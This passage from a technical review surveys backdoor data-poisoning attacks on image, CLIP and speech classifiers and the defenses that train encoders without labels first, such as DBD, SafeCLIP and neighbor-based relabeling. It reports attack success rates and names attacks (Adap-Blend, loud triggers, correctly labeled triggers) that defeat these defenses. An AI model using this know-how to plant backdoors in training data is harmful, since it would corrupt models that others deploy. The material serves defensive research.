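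For a small patch and a ResNet-50 encoder, the distance was larger for the poisoned image than for the clean one in 99.75 percent of random pairs. Adding the patch only to pictures whose captions already named the target lowered this to 96.75 percent, so triggered images can be separated from clean ones in CLIP without false captions. The true captions still share the word "banana", which may be enough to give the images a common direction. Li and colleagues used no text and found that triggered images of the target class overlapped with their class. Their trigger was a faint frequency pattern, however, so the trigger may also explain the difference.

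An apparently accidental backdoor in the same data supports the idea that a repeated caption can act as a label. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with identical captions in a public dataset of about 3 million image-caption pairs. They recovered a trigger pattern from a model trained on this dataset, and it worked on 92 percent of ImageNet test images.

It is less clear whether CLIP learns triggers unusually early, as supervised networks do. Bansal and colleagues tried a defense that looks for training pairs with low early loss. It found 65 percent of the BadNets pairs and 54 percent of the Blended pairs, but only 3 of 1,500 label-consistent ones. Huang, Erfani and colleagues poisoned a fifth as much of the data and found that using low loss to detect a patch did worse than chance, which means that poisoned pairs tended to have higher losses than clean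 ones. They also point out that a contrastive loss is a noisy signal because it depends on which other samples are in the batch.

### How cropping affects a patch

Together, the CLIP results make it unlikely that the loss function is the main cause. They don't show how much of the original difference comes from augmentation. When the trigger is a small patch, cropping is the obvious candidate.

The effect of random cropping depends strongly on where the patch is. If the images are 32 by 32 pixels and each view is a random 24-by-24 crop, the crop can start at 9 positions horizontally and 9 vertically. Only one of these 81 combinations contains all of a 5-by-5 patch in the corner.

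| Position of the patch | Whole patch in one view | Whole patch in both views |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in a corner | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Random for each image | 51% | 37% |
| Fixed in the center | 100% | 100% |

Real crops vary in size and shape, but the ranking should be the same.

The calculation fits the SimCLR results in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, where a patch on target-class images sometimes worked at random positions but not in a fixed corner. The pattern was the same with BYOL, where the attack success rate was 46 percent at random positions and 11 percent in a fixed corner, and with SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL, where the rates were 53 and 11 percent. Neither method pushes different images apart, so the effect of position doesn't depend on that part of the contrastive loss.

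The trigger's position seems to make no difference for BadNets. Huang and colleagues placed the square in each of the four corners and in the center. Attack success rates were above 99.6 percent for all five positions under ordinary supervised training, and between 0.5 and 1.4 percent under their full defense. The center had the lowest success rate of the five, even though crops remove it least often, which suggests that cropping was not the main reason the attack failed. However, the full defense also filters out suspicious images and retrains the network, which could hide a modest effect of position on the encoder.

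When the patch appears only on target-class images, an encoder that learns the patch can tie it to that class. Cropping can prevent this by keeping the encoder from learning the patch. In BadNets, only the false labels tie the patch to one class, so without them the encoder has no such link to learn, even if it learns the patch. Cropping therefore probably explains why some clean-label attacks fail in self-supervised training, while the missing labels better explain why BadNets fails.

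### Triggers that resemble augmentations

Cropping has little effect on triggers that cover the whole image, but other augmentations can make an encoder ignore them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, prove this for an ideal case. They consider an encoder that gives every augmented version of an image exactly the same features:

$$f(A_1(x)) = f(A_2(x)) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and all augmentations } A_1, A_2.$$

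If adding the trigger, $T$, is one of the augmentations, then $f(T(x)) = f(A(x))$ for every other augmentation $A$. A truck image with the trigger then has the same features as a recolored truck image without it. A classifier head takes only the features as input, so it can't classify one image as a cat and the other as a truck, and no backdoor is possible.

Real encoders only approximate this ideal. Zhang and colleagues argue that encoders also learn to ignore changes that merely resemble the augmentations, such as WaNet's slight warp. A network trained with SimCLR did not distinguish warped images from augmented ones well, and the two groups overlapped in a t-SNE plot. They also found that WaNet, a photo filter and another nearly invisible trigger worked well in supervised training but much less well in self-supervised encoders.

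That last comparison also changes the method of attack. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the training data of the supervised networks but attacked the self-supervised ones with BadEncoder, in which the attacker retrains a finished encoder. The results therefore don't show how well data poisoning with these triggers would work on self-supervised networks. They do support the idea that triggers are weaker when they resemble augmentations, because a trigger that Zhang and colleagues designed to differ from the augmentations in color and brightness succeeded 99 percent of the time on average. The design also pulled triggered images toward the target class, so the difference from the augmentations may not be the only reason the trigger succeeded.

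The fine-tuning experiments by Bansal and colleagues support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on only 10,000 clean pairs left WaNet with a success rate of 0.2 percent and BadNets with 53 percent. Geometric augmentations may have trained the encoder to ignore small warps, even though the fine-tuning data did not contain the trigger. They would have less effect on a patch, because no common augmentation pastes the same patch into images.

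If WaNet images stay with their source classes after SimCLR training, the cause could be the augmentations, the lack of labels or both. BadNets is a better test of the labels' effect because its trigger resembles the augmentations less than WaNet's does.

Some whole-image triggers work even when training includes augmentations that should erase them. The frequency trigger in the CTRL paper changes only the color information in an image, so converting a view to gray removes it completely. The attack still succeeded 85 percent of the time with SimCLR, even though training used random grayscale conversion. If the conversion affects one view in five, as in SimCLR's standard recipe, both views keep their color in 64 percent of pairs, which was evidently enough for the attack to work. Adding random noise to the training images had little effect up to a strength of 16 brightness levels. At 25 levels,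 the success rate fell to 16 percent, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points. To stop the attack, an augmentation therefore has to remove or drown out the trigger often.

### Augmentation when the labels stay

If augmentation were the main cause, strong augmentation should also weaken backdoors in supervised training. In principle it can, because it sometimes changes clean truck images in a way that resembles the trigger. Those images are still labeled "truck", so the trigger predicts the label "cat" less reliably.

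Huang and colleagues came close to testing the effect of augmentation when they set up WaNet. The original attack's "noise mode" adds images with random warps and correct labels to the training data so that the network responds only to one exact warp. For a supervised network, these images work much like an augmentation. On the 30-class subset of ImageNet, noise mode reduced the attack success rate from 96 to 32 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 81 to 79 percent. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack still succeeded 98.6 percent of the time with noise mode on. Random warps can therefore weaken a warp trigger even when the false labels remain, but not always.

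Changing images only at test time also has uneven effects. One defense that Huang and colleagues tested shrinks each image by 10 percent and pads the edge, which shifts and rescales the trigger. It reduced BadNets' success rate from 100 to 10 percent on CIFAR-10, but only from 90 to 46 percent on ImageNet. WaNet's success rate was still 86 percent on CIFAR-10 but only 4 percent on ImageNet. A small geometric change can therefore stop some triggers from working after training, but the same change during training might not have kept the encoder from learning them, because a network can also learn to recognize shifted and shrunken triggers.

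Huang and colleagues also cite a defense by Borgnia and colleagues (2021) that relies on strong augmentation during training, but their comparison has no supervised run with SimCLR's augmentations. That run would be the most direct test of whether augmentation alone can keep BadNets images with their source classes. The ablation in which the backdoor returned with a supervised encoder doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because swapping the encoder changes the labels, the loss and the augmentation together.

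### An experiment that would separate the causes

A crossed experiment would vary each factor while holding the others fixed. Four kinds of training cover the combinations of labels and loss:

| | Cross-entropy | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | Ordinary supervised training | Training that pulls together all images with the same label |
| No labels | Training that treats each image as its own class | SimCLR |

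Researchers would run each of the four training methods twice, once with only cropping and flipping and once with SimCLR's full set of augmentations. All eight runs should use the same network, batch size, number of image views, and extra layers between the encoder and the loss. Huang and colleagues ran two of these eight combinations, ordinary supervised training with light augmentation and SimCLR with strong augmentation.

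For BadNets, the three explanations predict different outcomes. If the false labels are the cause, triggered images should separate from their source classes in feature space in all four runs with labels and in none of the others. If weak augmentation is the cause, they should separate in the four runs with weak augmentation. If cross-entropy is the cause, they should separate even when each image is its own class and the network is never trained on a false label.

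The causes could also combine. Let $s_{la}$ be the share of a triggered image's nearest clean neighbors that belong to its source class, where $l$ is 1 if training uses the poisoned labels and $a$ is 1 if it uses strong augmentation. For a given loss, the effect of the labels is $s_{1a} - s_{0a}$, and

$$(s_{11} - s_{01}) - (s_{10} - s_{00})$$

measures how much that effect depends on augmentation. Suppose the share is 10 percent in both runs with labels, and without labels it is 60 percent with light augmentation and 90 percent with strong augmentation. The labels then reduce it by 50 points in one case and by 80 in the other. Both factors would matter, but strong augmentation would help only once the labels were gone.

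The measurements should use triggered test images from classes other than the target, and distances in the encoder's feature space. Measuring the share of neighbors that come from the target class, and the share that also carry the trigger, would help locate the images. Each of the eight setups also needs a run on clean data, because a trigger can shift an image's features without poisoning, as the overlay did in the clean CLIP model.

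A second poisoned dataset should have the trigger only on correctly labeled target-class images, at random positions and without noise obscuring the subject. All of its labels would be correct, so the labels could have a much smaller effect or even the opposite one.

Some of the eight encoders may group images poorly by subject, for example if SimCLR without color distortion relies on the color shortcut that Chen and colleagues found. In such an encoder, triggered trucks may lie far from other trucks simply because clean trucks do too. Researchers would need to report how often clean images have neighbors of their own class and compare triggered images against that rate.

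With two poisoned datasets and one clean one, the design needs 24 encoders, or 72 if each run is repeated three times. This is feasible on CIFAR-10, where Huang and colleagues trained their models on a single consumer graphics card. They estimated that SimCLR takes about four times as much compute as supervised training.

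## Defenses that learn features first and fit labels afterwards

False labels are probably the main reason BadNets images leave their source classes, so a defender can try withholding the labels until the encoder has finished learning. Huang and colleagues used this idea in their decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD). The defender controls the training but has no clean data for comparison and doesn't know which images, if any, an attacker has altered.

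### The three stages of DBD

DBD starts by removing every label and training the encoder with SimCLR, for 100 passes through the data in the main experiments.

It freezes the encoder and trains the classifier head for 10 passes over all the images with their original labels, including the false ones. It then ranks the images by loss and treats the labels of the half with the lowest loss as correct.

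In the last stage, DBD unfreezes the encoder and fine-tunes the whole network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains on labeled and unlabeled images together. DBD keeps the labels of the trusted half and discards the other labels, which MixMatch replaces with guesses based on the network's own predictions. This stage takes 190 passes on CIFAR-10. DBD ranks the images again after each pass, so they can move in and out of the trusted half.

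The ranking doesn't have to identify the poisoned images precisely. A clean image in the untrusted half loses only its label, so DBD can discard 25,000 labels to avoid 2,500 bad ones.

### False labels as scattered noise

BadNets shows why ranking by loss works. With 5 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, about 250 images from each of the other nine classes are mislabeled "cat", and together they make up 31 percent of the images with that label.

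After SimCLR training, however, the triggered images lie with their source classes. The truck region of feature space contains about 4,750 images labeled "truck" and 250 labeled "cat", so 5 percent of its labels are wrong. The same holds for the other eight source classes. The head is therefore trained on 2,250 mislabeled images spread across nine regions as label noise, instead of on one consistent group.

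If the encoder ignores the trigger and gives all 5,000 trucks the same features, the head must give them all the same probabilities. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when these probabilities match the label shares, 95 percent "truck" and 5 percent "cat". The loss is then $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ for a clean truck and $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ for a triggered one, so ranking by loss separates them perfectly. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the two losses are 0.22 and 1.6. The order would reverse only if more than half of the trucks had the false label.

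Huang and colleagues widen this gap by training the head with symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for data with wrong labels. It adds a second term in which the prediction and the label swap roles. If $p_y$ is the probability that the head gives to an image's label, the loss is

$$\ell = -a \ln p_y + b\,c\,(1 - p_y),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights, and $c$ is a positive constant that replaces $-\ln 0$, which would be infinite. DBD sets $a$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 1.

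The second term is at most $bc$, however badly a label fits, so partly fitting a few wrong labels reduces the total loss only a little. If $c$ is 4, the loss in the truck example is lowest when the head gives "cat" a probability of about 0.14 percent instead of 5 percent. The loss is then about 4.7 for a triggered truck and 0.006 for a clean one. Huang and colleagues also measured a much wider gap between triggered and clean samples with symmetric cross-entropy, for BadNets at a 20 percent poisoning rate.

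This reasoning doesn't cover the label-consistent attack. All 1,250 of its poisoned images show cats and have the label "cat", so they add no label noise. In Huang and colleagues' plot, these images lay among the clean cat images. That doesn't fit their suggestion that adversarial noise makes a network represent the poisoned images as similar to other classes, which would scatter them in feature space.

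### Results and ablation

DBD reduced the attack success rate to below 2 percent in every main experiment. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DBD | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100 | 0.96 | 94.92 | 92.41 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 98.25 | 1.73 | 94.14 | 92.18 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 98.64 | 0.39 | 94.29 | 91.20 |
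| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 99.19 | 0.34 | 94.82 | 91.45 |
| ImageNet-30, BadNets | 90.49 | 0.26 | 80.23 | 80.99 |
| ImageNet-30, Blended | 95.57 | 0.16 | 82.07 | 81.63 |
| ImageNet-30, WaNet | 96.22 | 0.33 | 80.98 | 82.05 |

On CIFAR-10, DBD lowered clean accuracy by two to three points, but by 5.2 points for a version of the label-consistent attack with weaker noise. On ImageNet-30 there was almost no drop, and two of the three models became slightly more accurate. DBD also worked on a small set of face photographs, where the attack success rate was at most 0.17 percent.

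Neural Cleanse, a defense that reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it, had the advantage of some clean data in these tests. It reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 2.3 percent on CIFAR-10 but left WaNet's at 98.5 percent. Adding noise to the training updates left BadNets at 14.6 percent and reduced clean accuracy to 44 percent.

DBD was not sensitive to the choice of self-supervised method. With MoCo-v2 or BYOL in place of SimCLR, attack success on CIFAR-10 was between 0.17 and 1.30 percent across the four attacks, and clean accuracy was between 90 and 93 percent. BYOL doesn't push different images apart, so the defense doesn't depend on that part of the contrastive loss. DBD also remained effective when Huang and colleagues poisoned 20 percent of the images. However, all these attacks were designed for labeled data.

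The ablation shows what each part of DBD contributes. The figures are again percentages for CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the range of clean accuracy over the four attacks.

| Training | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 98.25 | 99.19 | 98.64 | 94–95 |
| DBD with a supervised encoder | 100 | 99.93 | 98.50 | 98.40 | 82–94 |
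| Frozen self-supervised encoder, head with cross-entropy | 5.20 | 12.19 | 5.87 | 9.48 | 80–82 |
| Same, head with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.12 | 6.24 | 5.43 | 7.08 | 81–82 |
| Same, head then fine-tuned on the trusted half | 4.02 | 3.70 | 1.44 | 5.87 | 77–79 |
| Full DBD | 0.96 | 1.73 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 91–92 |

Training the encoder without labels provides most of the protection, since the frozen encoder alone leaves attack success at only 5 to 12 percent. Symmetric cross-entropy helps mainly against the Blended attack. Fine-tuning only the head on the trusted half reduces attack success further but lowers clean accuracy, because it discards the other 25,000 images. Full DBD uses those images without their labels and also adjusts the encoder, which raises clean accuracy by about ten points over the frozen encoder.

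With a supervised encoder, the later stages don't help, probably because the triggered images already form a compact group with a single label. The head can easily fit such a group, so its images have a low loss and enter the trusted half. Fine-tuning then reinforces the backdoor.

Huang and colleagues estimate that the three stages take about 4, 0.6 and 2 times as long as ordinary supervised training, or 6.6 times in total. Sabolić and colleagues measured 19,282 seconds for DBD on CIFAR-10, about 6.5 times as long as their supervised run with brief fine-tuning. The two groups disagree about which part takes longest. Sabolić and colleagues say it is MixMatch, and in their own defense, 100 passes of SimCLR took only 2,172 seconds.

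### Detectors that need a trigger cluster

Two older defenses, activation clustering and spectral signatures, rely on the cluster that DBD tries to prevent. Both start by training a network on the poisoned data with its labels. Activation clustering then splits the images with a given label into two groups according to their features. Spectral signatures finds the direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) in which the features of a class vary most, and scores each image by how far it lies from the class average $\mu$ in that direction:

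$$s(x) = \left((f(x) - \mu) \cdot v\right)^2.$$

It removes the images with the highest scores. Neither method compares an image's label with its subject. Both require that training on the labels has grouped the triggered images together, apart from the clean images with the same label. DBD's ranking, by contrast, requires that triggered images stay close to their source classes in feature space, where their false labels conflict with the labels around them.

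Huang and colleagues compared DBD's ranking with spectral signatures by using each to remove the same number of images labeled "cat". The table shows the percentage of removed images that were poisoned. If images were removed at random, about a third would be poisoned in the poisoned-label attacks and a quarter in the label-consistent attack.

| Attack | Spectral signatures, 375 removed | DBD, 375 removed | Spectral signatures, 2,250 removed | DBD, 2,250 removed |
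|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.7 | 100 | 80.7 | 70.1 |
| Blended | 0.8 | 97.9 | 35.3 | 75.2 |
| WaNet | 0 | 100 | 7.4 | 97.5 |
| Label-consistent | 2.4 | 43.5 | 13.8 | 32.5 |

Spectral signatures detected the BadNets images well, and at the larger number it did better than DBD. On WaNet it did far worse than chance, so the images that stood out most in the class were nearly all clean. DBD's ranking works for all three attacks with false labels but only modestly for the label-consistent attack, as expected when the labels are true.

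Even so, only 13 of the 1,250 label-consistent images entered DBD's trusted half. The weak ranking within the class doesn't easily explain such a low number, since the 2,250 cat images with the highest loss included about 730 of the poisoned ones and the other 2,750 included about 520. The number is probably low because the trusted half contained few cats of any kind. DBD selects that half across all classes, and cats are usually the hardest CIFAR-10 class to recognize. For the attacks with false labels, the trusted half contained 8 poisoned images for BadNets, 6 for Blended and 38 for WaNet.

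Huang and colleagues also trained new networks on the data that the older detectors had not removed. After activation clustering, BadNets and Blended failed completely, but the detector had removed so many clean images that clean accuracy fell to 86 and 77 percent. It removed none of the label-consistent images, and that attack still succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. After spectral signatures, all four attacks succeeded at least 98 percent of the time. This is partly because the detector could remove at most 1,500 images per class, and the poisoned-label attacks had put 2,500 poisoned images in one class. When Wang and colleagues gave the detector the number of poisoned images as an input, it reduced BadNets' success rate to 3.2 percent.

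*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tests more directly whether the two kinds of detector need different feature spaces. Dey and Islam used FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. It chooses 1,500 CIFAR-10 images to relabel so that training on them affects a network in nearly the same way as training on triggered images would. The network then responds to the trigger even though no training image contains it.

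Dey and Islam ran the same detectors on the features of the poisoned network and on those of DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had trained on web images without labels. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. For an attack that turns dogs into cats, the results were:

| Detector | Poisoned network's features | DINOv2 features |
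|---|---|---|
| Share of the 20 nearest neighbors with a different label | 0.546 | 0.967 |
| Activation clustering within the target class | 0.903 | 0.122 |

The neighbor check, which compares a sample's label with its neighbors' labels, works only if the false labels have not influenced the encoder. Activation clustering fails on such an encoder because it relies on that influence. The neighbor check reached 0.995 on the features of a supervised network trained with correct labels, so supervised training itself does not make it fail.

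The evidence has limits. DINOv2 never trained on the poisoned images, so it doesn't exactly match DBD's first stage, and it already recognizes CIFAR-10 classes with about 96 percent accuracy. FLIP's training images also contain no trigger that an encoder could learn without labels.

Detection scores don't reliably predict how safe the retrained network will be. In the dog-to-cat test, a standard method for finding wrong labels had a slightly higher AUROC (0.959) than a method that compares each image with the average features of every class (0.951). But after each method removed 2,728 images and the network was retrained, attack success was 67 percent with the standard method and 26 percent with class averages. AUROC is calculated over the whole ranking, but a defender removes only the images at the top.

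### Tests of DBD by other researchers

Wang and colleagues ran DBD alongside both older detectors and their own defense, which checks labels against neighbors in SimCLR space. They poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 5,000 for WaNet. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Defense | Faint checkerboard | BadNets | Blended patch | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 67.6 |
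| Activation clustering | 100 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 68.9 |
| Spectral signatures | 97.4 | 3.2 | 49.9 | 63.5 |
| DBD | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Neighbor vote | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Energy score | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The last two rows are versions of Wang and colleagues' own defense. DBD did best or close to best in every column, with clean accuracy of about 92 percent, which supports the original results. Activation clustering worked against the two small patches but not against the triggers that cover the whole image. Spectral signatures worked only against BadNets, even though Wang and colleagues gave both detectors the target class.

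DBD failed when Wang and colleagues added more images with the checkerboard. Attack success rose to nearly 100 percent and clean accuracy fell. They suspect the repeated ranking in the last stage caused this. If a few poisoned images enter the trusted half, the network learns a little of the backdoor, which lowers the loss of other poisoned images, so more of them enter after the next pass. Huang and colleagues saw no such failure at a 20 percent poisoning rate, so the failure may depend on the trigger.

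Sabolić and colleagues tested DBD against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Their figures for the four attacks that Huang and colleagues used match the original ones and are probably copied. Among the three new attacks, DBD reduced attack success to 0.5 percent for a trigger that differs from image to image and to 1.8 percent for Adap-Patch. However, Adap-Blend succeeded 99.97 percent of the time against DBD, compared with 64.9 percent with no defense.

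Adap-Blend is one of the attacks designed to hide poisoned images among the target class. Besides 500 triggered images with false labels, it adds 500 "cover" images that contain the trigger but keep their true labels. The cover images weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. One possible reason for DBD's failure is that it removes the labels of many cover images and uses the network to predict new ones. If the network has begun to learn the backdoor, it will predict the target class for these images, and they will then strengthen the backdoor they had weakened. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

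The same attack defeated ASD, a 2023 defense by Gao and colleagues that also splits the data into trusted and untrusted parts and trains with MixMatch. ASD uses a few clean images from each class, but attack success rates were still 93.9 percent for Adap-Blend and 100 percent for Adap-Patch.

### Restoring the true labels

A filter that misses a few poisoned images may provide almost no protection. Only 32 of the 1,000 BadNets images passed Wang and colleagues' neighbor vote, which accepts an image if its label is the most common one among its neighbors. A network trained on the accepted images still assigned 68.9 percent of triggered test images to the target class.

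They therefore relabel some rejected images instead of discarding them. If the neighbors of a "cat" image agree strongly enough that it is a truck, they return the image to the training set as a truck. They set the threshold at the level of agreement that 20 percent of the accepted images exceed. Each triggered truck labeled "truck" weakens the link between the trigger and "cat". If 500 such images return with their true labels and 32 keep the label "cat", the trigger predicts "cat" only 6 percent of the time.

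The energy score replaces the vote with a weighted average over all images. Leaving out a factor that is the same for every class, it assigns image $i$ to the class $c$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{k:\,y_k = c} \exp\left(z_i \cdot z_k / \tau\right),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images with label $c$, and $z_i$ and $z_k$ are features from SimCLR's projection head. Close neighbors count far more than distant ones, and dividing by $n_c$ keeps the target class from gaining an advantage through its extra images.

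Relabeling and filtering work much better together than separately. For BadNets with the neighbor vote, the attack success rate was 68.9 percent with filtering alone, 79.8 percent with relabeling alone and 4.2 percent with both. On unpoisoned data, the procedure lowers clean accuracy by about three points because it always rejects some images.

Sabolić and colleagues replace the vote with the probability densities $p_k$ that they fit to the SimCLR features of each class. They first look for a target class. For attacks that leave images with their source classes, they expect the density of the target class to spread over the other classes, because it was fitted partly to images of them. They then score every image with the suspected target label $y$:

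$$s_y(z) = \frac{p_y(z)}{\max_{k \neq y} p_k(z)}.$$

A triggered truck labeled "airplane" has a low score because it fits the truck class well. If the attack pushes images away from all the clean data, poisoned images have a very high score because every other density is close to zero. The defense must therefore identify the type of attack before removing images from either end of the ranking.

In the first case, it keeps the 30 percent of the target-label images that look cleanest, relabels the 15 percent that look most suspicious with their best-fitting other class, and drops the rest. It trains an ordinary classifier on the kept images and all the other classes, then fine-tunes it on the relabeled images for two passes. The attack success rates in percent show how much this short final step matters:

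| Training data | Fine-tuned on relabeled images | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full poisoned set | No | 100 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 81.0 |
| Full poisoned set | Yes | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Filtered set | No | 95.9 | 51.0 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Filtered set | Yes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

After a network had learned a backdoor from the full poisoned set, Sabolić and colleagues nearly removed the backdoor with two passes over relabeled images. Relabeling alone weakened the backdoor much less in Wang and colleagues' experiments, probably because they trained on the relabeled images together with poisoned images that still had false labels. Sabolić and colleagues used the relabeled images last, when no false labels could counteract them.

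Their defense averaged a 0.48 percent attack success rate and 92.6 percent clean accuracy across all seven attacks on CIFAR-10. It took 6,013 seconds, less than a third of DBD's time, because it doesn't use MixMatch. The 2025 variational defense by Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić extends the approach by treating the true labels as unknowns to be inferred during training.

Sabolić and colleagues also tried other encoders. Features from a pretrained CLIP model worked about as well as SimCLR's, with attack success below 1 percent, so a defender may not need to train an encoder on the suspect images. With a supervised encoder, attack success was 76 percent for Blended and 6 percent for BadNets, but only 0.4 percent for WaNet. Training the encoder without labels is therefore not always necessary, although DBD needed it for all four attacks in its ablation.

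The defense can fail because it has to find the target class. When only 50 of the 50,000 images contained the BadNets trigger, it didn't find the class and so changed nothing, leaving attack success at 99.1 percent. DBD, which doesn't look for a target class, reduced attack success to 2.5 percent.

### Withholding captions from CLIP

In image-text training, captions take the place of labels. Bansal and colleagues found in their experiments that adding a self-supervised loss did little against false captions. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) argue in *Better Safe than Sorry* that this loss can even help the attacker if the encoder first groups triggered images together and the image-text loss then ties that group to its false captions. Their defense, SafeCLIP, is meant to exclude all false captions from the image-text loss.

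The defense first trains the image and text encoders separately for five passes, so that pictures group with similar pictures and captions with similar captions. It then trains them together for one pass with the image-text loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This is enough to connect large groups, such as pictures of cats and captions about cats, but not to connect a cat picture containing the trigger with a caption about planes.

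SafeCLIP then measures the cosine similarity between each picture and its caption, and fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the values. Pairs with a probability above 90 percent of belonging to the Gaussian with the higher mean form the safe set. In one example, this reduced the share of poisoned pairs from 500 to about 4 per million. SafeCLIP then applies the image-text loss only to the safe set, which grows during training. It continues to train on the remaining pictures and captions separately, much as DBD keeps untrusted images without their labels.

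Yang and colleagues report that the success rates of backdoor attacks fell from as high as 100 percent to 0 percent, with no loss of performance on clean data. The safe set has to be very clean from the start, because ordinary CLIP training can make poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones after one pass, even when only 1 pair in 10,000 is poisoned.

They also found that when many images share a trigger patch, training on images alone can gather them into a tight cluster. To counter this, they match each image with its nearest neighbor in a random pool instead of with another view of itself. The neighbor often lacks the trigger, so the patch is less useful for finding the match.

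### Spoken commands

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to sound. The dataset has 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes. The attacker takes 10 percent of the recordings in a large class of miscellaneous words, adds a quiet clap and labels them "left". The 5,407 poisoned recordings outnumber the 3,577 real examples of "left".

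The defense trains an encoder on all the recordings with DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself when the two are given differently altered versions of the same recording. It then sorts the features into 1,000 clusters and keeps only the recordings whose label is the most common one in their cluster. Finally, it adjusts the features to separate the remaining labels better and uses them in a second round.

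The arithmetic is the same as for images. About 60 percent of the "left" labels are false, but only about 10 percent of the recordings of miscellaneous words have the wrong label, so correct labels should outnumber wrong ones in most clusters.

| Defense | Attack success (%) | Poisoned recordings removed (%) | Clean recordings removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation clustering | 99.26 | 4.23 | 24.39 |
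| Spectral signatures | 99.51 | 70.27 | 43.29 |
| DINO, one round | 1.72 | 99.57 | 7.42 |
| DINO, two rounds | 0.25 | 99.72 | 5.50 |

Two rounds left attack success at 0.25 percent, the same as a perfect filter. Activation clustering removed mostly clean recordings. A method that treats the smaller group in a class as suspicious would flag the wrong group here, because the poisoned recordings outnumber the clean ones.

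The few poisoned samples that the defense missed mattered for speech too. When the trigger was a dog's bark, the defense removed 97.6 percent of the poisoned recordings, but the 130 or so that remained were enough to give the attack a success rate of 22 percent.

Thebaud and colleagues also tried removing recordings from only the most suspicious class. This reduced the loss of clean data from 5.5 to 0.3 percent but raised attack success to 5.2 percent. In a test where the attacker poisoned recordings of "no", a much smaller class, the defense chose the wrong class and the attack succeeded 97.5 percent of the time.

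The full defense failed when the clap was played at 50 percent of its original volume instead of 10 percent. It removed only 0.02 percent of the poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. The clap was probably prominent enough for the encoder to group the recordings by it without labels. "Left" would then be the most common label in those clusters, and the defense would accept the false labels as correct.

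## Decoupled defenses when the attack targets the encoder

The loud clap defeated the speech defense even though nobody had designed it to influence training without labels. An attacker who expects a decoupled defense can alter samples to influence that training. Withholding false labels would then offer little protection, because the encoder would learn to link the trigger to the target class.

### Attacks that DBD's threat model allows

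Huang and colleagues set aside three earlier papers on backdoors in self-supervised training as needing control over more than the data, but only BadEncoder needs it. Saha and colleagues alter only images, and Carlini and Terzis, who attacked CLIP, alter only images and captions. The attacker in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* also changes only the data, without knowing the encoder, the classifier head or the training method. These data-only attacks fall within DBD's threat model, in which the attacker can change the data but not the rest of training. Huang and colleagues did not test any of them.

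They set aside an attack on semi-supervised training for the same reason. Such attacks are relevant to DBD because its last stage is semi-supervised. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) describes another attack that altered only unlabeled images, at a poisoning rate of 0.2 percent, and succeeded 97 percent of the time. The result doesn't carry over directly to DBD, where an attacker can't choose which images lose their labels.

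### The adaptive test

Huang and colleagues tested DBD against an attacker who knew about the defense, had the entire clean dataset, and knew what kind of network the defender would train. The attacker used a whole-image trigger designed to make triggered images form their own cluster. The attack succeeded 99.70 percent of the time against ordinary training and 1.02 percent of the time against DBD. Clean accuracy with DBD was 93.2 percent.

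The trigger presumably didn't hide the original images completely. If it had, all triggered test inputs would have been identical, and the success rate would have been either 0 or 100 percent.

Their explanation is that a trigger tuned to one encoder loses most of its effect on a retrained one. This may be right for triggers that exploit peculiarities of one encoder, but the triggers that Sun and colleagues generated worked even on clean encoders because they resembled the target class. Retraining also gives no such protection against plain patches or frequency patterns, which aren't tuned to any encoder.

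The test also covers only one way of attacking the encoder. That attack relied on the labels to connect the trigger cluster to the target class, whereas attacks on unlabeled data are designed to make the encoder itself form that link.

### How a correctly labeled trigger could pass through DBD

If an attacker adds a trigger to some cat images without changing their labels, the encoder may learn to associate the trigger with cats in DBD's first stage. In the second stage, the head learns from correct labels to classify this region of feature space as "cat". DBD then ranks samples by loss to identify labels that don't fit their images, but the poisoned images are labeled correctly. They can therefore enter the trusted half, and fine-tuning on them is unlikely to remove the association between the trigger and cats.

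Li and colleagues tested DBD's ranking step with a contrastive encoder by comparing the classifier's confidence on poisoned images with its confidence on clean images of the target class. The average confidence was similar, and it varied less for the poisoned images, so no simple threshold would single them out. They concluded that DBD would probably fail, but they didn't run its semi-supervised fine-tuning or measure attack success afterwards.

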